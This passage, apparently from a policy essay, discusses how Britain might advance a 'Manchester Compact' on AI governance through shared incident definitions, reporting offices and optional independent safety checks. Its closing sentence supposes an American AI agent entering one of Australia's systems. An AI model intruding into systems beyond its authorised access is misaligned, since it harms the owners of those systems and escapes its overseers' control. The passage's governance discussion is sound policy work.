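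Some of the Manchester Compact's four parts depend less on the United States and China than others. Britain could ask every G20 member to adopt a common definition of a serious incident and to have an office that receives reports, building on the channel Washington and Beijing have already agreed to. It could then offer independent safety checks as an optional commitment. Such a compact would not oversee internal development in the two leading countries, but it would give Australia, for example, an office in Washington to call the next time an American AI agent enters one of its systems.
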